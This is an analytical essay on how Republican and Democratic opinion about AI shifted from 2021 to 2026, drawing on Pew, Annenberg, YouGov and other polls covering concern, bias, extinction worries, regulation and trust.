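*How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reports the 2021 figures. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the later changes and draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults.

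After ChatGPT's release, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The parties then converged as Republican concern fell by nine points and Democratic concern rose by five. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the national figure barely moved. By June 2025 the two parties' answers were almost identical. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports that 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited, and that 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned.

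It is unclear why Republicans were initially more concerned, but education explains little of the 14-point party gap. In 2021, 40% of people without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of graduates. Even if the share of graduates had been 15 points higher among Democrats, that eight-point difference would account for only about one point of the gap.

Social media may have mattered more. In the same Pew Research Center survey, most people thought the programs that social media companies use to find false information were probably or definitely censoring political views. Republicans were more negative about these programs than Democrats were. Some Republicans may have thought of AI mainly as software that removed posts they agreed with, though Pew did not check whether opinions of the programs were connected to opinions of AI.

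Pew's article on its June 2026 survey breaks down the answers by age but not by party. The national figure of 52% isn't enough to work out how each party answered, because it would be about the same if the share had risen by two points in both parties or if it had risen to 57% among Democrats and fallen to 47% among Republicans.

In other polls from 2026, Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. In the spring, the figures were 45% and 38%. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven points, so neither result is firm evidence of a difference between the parties.

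In YouGov's September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a partisan gap far too large to be chance. The poll came after that month's warnings about extinction, so the gap may have widened over the summer. But the questions were also different, and the 29% excludes Republicans who think AI's risks are serious but not *very* serious.

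### The same list, with different levels of worry

The party gap is clearer when pollsters ask about particular effects of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13, some in spring 2026 and some in summer. The table shows the share of each party expecting a negative effect over the next ten years.

| Effect on | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 74% | 65% |
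| Jobs | Summer | 66% | 50% |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 66% | 57% |
| Environment | Summer | 58% | 37% |
| Accuracy of news and information | Summer | 57% | 45% |
| Education and skills | Summer | 46% | 33% |
| Competition with China | Spring | 47% | 40% |
| The economy | Spring | 45% | 30% |
| Medical research | Spring | 17% | 13% |

Democrats were more pessimistic about all 13 effects, and for ten of them the gap was too large to be easily explained by chance. Yet the two parties share most of their priorities. Among the six effects in the summer survey, privacy ranked first in both parties, and jobs and children's safety were the next two. Hardly anyone in either party expected AI to harm medical research.

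The environment is the main exception. It had the widest partisan gap, 21 points, and ranked higher among Democrats' worries than among Republicans'. The gap probably reflects views about the environment more than views about AI. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the effects of technology in general, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about the environment.

Democrats also worried more than Republicans about their own work. In the spring, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Among only those who were working, the shares were about 48% and 31%.

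Differences in AI use cannot explain these gaps. In the summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, and about a third of each party used it heavily. People at the ideological extremes differ more. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of very liberal adults and 61% of very conservative adults had ever used AI, but 28% of the very conservative used it regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal. Heavy users tend to be more hopeful about AI's effect on the country, so regular use might explain some of the difference between those two groups.

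### Worry about bias leans left

In its early 2026 survey about technology in general, YouGov asked about both worries. These are the shares who were very or somewhat concerned:

| Concern about technology | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its effect on discrimination | 70% | 44% |
| Its effect on economic inequality | 70% | 44% |
| That it will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Its effect on moral values | 63% | 75% |

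Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to worry about discrimination, almost three times the gap over extinction. But more Republicans than Democrats were concerned about moral values. Each party seems to fear that technology will worsen the problems it already cares about. Extinction isn't a social problem that either party usually focuses on, which may be why opinion on it was less divided.

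Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, which asked specifically about AI, found a much weaker link in the same direction. Travis M. reports that more conservative respondents tended to worry less about bias and discrimination (a correlation of −0.16) and about inequality (−0.22). None of the other 14 worries, including superintelligence, had a notable link with conservatism. Those 14 include ideological bias, so progressives and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might favor one political outlook.

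A correlation of −0.16 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, about 45% of the more conservative half of the sample would be more worried about bias than average, compared with 55% of the more progressive half. That ten-point gap is much smaller than YouGov's 26-point gap, perhaps partly because YouGov compared supporters of the two parties and left out independents, who tend to be in between. Some Republicans may also object to the word "discrimination" in any context but accept that an AI system could be unfair.

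The contrast between bias and superintelligence is also less sharp than it looks. Bias only just passed the 0.15 cut-off for being mentioned, and superintelligence could have had a correlation of −0.14 and been left out. With 403 participants, the 95% confidence interval for bias runs from about −0.25 to −0.06, so the two correlations could easily be equal. The correlation with bias would not stay statistically significant after a strict correction for the 192 correlations that Travis M. examined, though the correlation with inequality would. YouGov's much larger survey is therefore better evidence that discrimination divides Americans more than extinction does.

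These results also show that politics explains very little of why people who worry about bias tend to fear catastrophe too. If ideology were the only thing connecting two worries, the correlation between them would be the product of each one's correlation with ideology. The correlation with ideology was −0.16 for bias and, since it was too weak to be reported, no stronger than −0.15 for superintelligence. Ideology alone would therefore produce a correlation of at most 0.024, compared with the 0.49 found between the ethics and danger statements in Pulse.

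### Is fear of extinction becoming a liberal worry?

In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed near 45%. Liberals went from being three points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more concerned.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise in liberals' concern. YouGov's polls usually include roughly 1,100 people, of whom perhaps 300 call themselves liberal. After allowing for weighting, a difference between two groups of 300 must exceed about ten points to be statistically significant.

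The gap probably began to open before the warnings of September 2026. In the survey from early that year, Democrats were already nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about a technology ending the human race. That question did not specify a technology, and the nine-point gap is between parties rather than ideologies, so the growth from nine points to 17 does not reliably measure what happened over the summer.

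Rethink Priorities found a gap even earlier, in its survey of February to April 2025. Democrats agreed most that AI poses a significant danger to humanity, followed by independents and then Republicans. The order was the same for both versions of the statement about bias and privacy, and Democrats also reported more daily worry about AI. But in June 2025 the parties were level on the Pew question, and in October Clearer Thinking found no link between politics and people's average level of concern.

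However, the danger statement also called for action, so Republicans who believed in the danger but disliked regulation had a reason to disagree. In the same survey, Democrats and independents were about equally opposed to developing AI faster, which suggests that Republicans differed from both groups on policy as well as on the risks.

Travis M. wrote after the October 2025 survey that concern about AI had not been politicized, and added "Yet". The YouGov figures suggest that concern about extinction has since begun to be politicized, but they don't show that extinction now divides people the way bias does. The two 2026 YouGov polls compared different groups, and the one on discrimination was not specifically about AI. Even taken at face value, the 17-point gap over extinction is smaller than the 26-point gap over discrimination.

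A regular survey with matching questions about AI bias and AI extinction would give better evidence. If extinction is becoming a partisan issue, the gap between the parties on extinction should grow towards their gap on bias, even among people of the same age. Young adults lean Democratic, and their general concern about AI has risen fastest since 2024, so some of the apparent shift among liberals could be a shift among the young.

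The correlation between the two worries should also rise a little. If conservatism came to have a correlation of −0.3 with each worry, politics alone would contribute 0.09 to the correlation between them, up from almost nothing.

Such a survey would work best if it followed the same people over time, because people can change their politics as well as their worries. If someone became alarmed about AI and began to call themselves liberal, the liberal figure would rise even if no existing liberal had become more afraid. An implausible number of people would have to switch to produce the whole 19-point rise, but switching could account for part of it.

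### What each party wants the government to do

Majorities of both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of summer 2026, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans held that view. The Republican figure had been 53% in the spring, but a five-point change could easily be due to chance. Most other Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought it had done too much.

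Republicans have long been more wary of regulation than Democrats, even when they were also more worried about AI. In August 2023, Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, reported a Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought that regulation of AI would go too far. Worry about AI can therefore rise without a rise in support for government action.

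Specific rules can be popular with both parties. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, then even if every opponent was a Republican, only three in ten Republicans were opposed.

The parties disagree more about whom to trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union, which already had a comprehensive AI law. Most people in both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

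Democrats prefer federal to state action despite their distrust of Washington. When Annenberg asked in the spring of 2026 who should take the lead, 57% of Democrats chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Republicans favored the federal government by 47% to 15%, and more of them were unsure.

### Why did the pattern change?

One explanation is that people worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it. Republicans were the more concerned party while Joe Biden was president, but they no longer were five months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Confidence in regulators changed even more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in regulators.

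| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Republicans had been 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government, but Democrats later became 13 points more likely than Republicans to distrust it, as this explanation predicts. But the question is about the government, so a change of president would probably affect the answers even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Most Republicans also still lacked confidence in the government when their own party ran it.

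Control of the White House also doesn't explain some of the shifts. Democrats' concern about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. Republicans turned against AI data centers even with Trump in office. In the Annenberg panel, the share of Republicans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Democrats opposed rose from 57% to 69%.

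Another explanation is that Democrats have come to distrust the companies that make AI. In 2024 the parties were equally doubtful that companies would use it responsibly. By 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans, though the share of all Americans with doubts was 59% in both years. The Axios Harris poll, which ranks large companies by reputation, found a similar split. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the same poll, however, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not far below the 44% of Republicans who said so. Many Democrats seem to distinguish the technology from the firms that sell it.

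Distrust of companies is hard to separate from the change of president. The Washington Times links the split to an administration that favors AI and deregulation. Democrats may dislike AI companies because they see them as Trump's allies, or they may have become worried about AI first and then blamed its makers. Surveys taken two years apart can't show which opinion changed first.

Voters could also be taking cues from politicians they trust. This fits the Democratic trend better than the Republican one, because Republican leaders have taken conflicting positions on AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) describes a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a measure that would have restricted states' power to regulate AI, and Senate Republicans later began investigating AI companies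 over child safety. The split might be why conservatives' fear of extinction has hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that they follow politicians, since the trend would look the same if they ignored what politicians said.

The influence of politicians is the easiest of these explanations to test. Researchers could show random groups the same warning about extinction and attribute it to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody. If politicians influence opinion, people should worry more when the warning comes from a senator in their own party. None of the polls described here did this. The reversal of trust in the government partly tests the White House explanation, but no one has made the same comparison for fear of extinction. That would require results by party for the same question, asked just before and just after a change of president.
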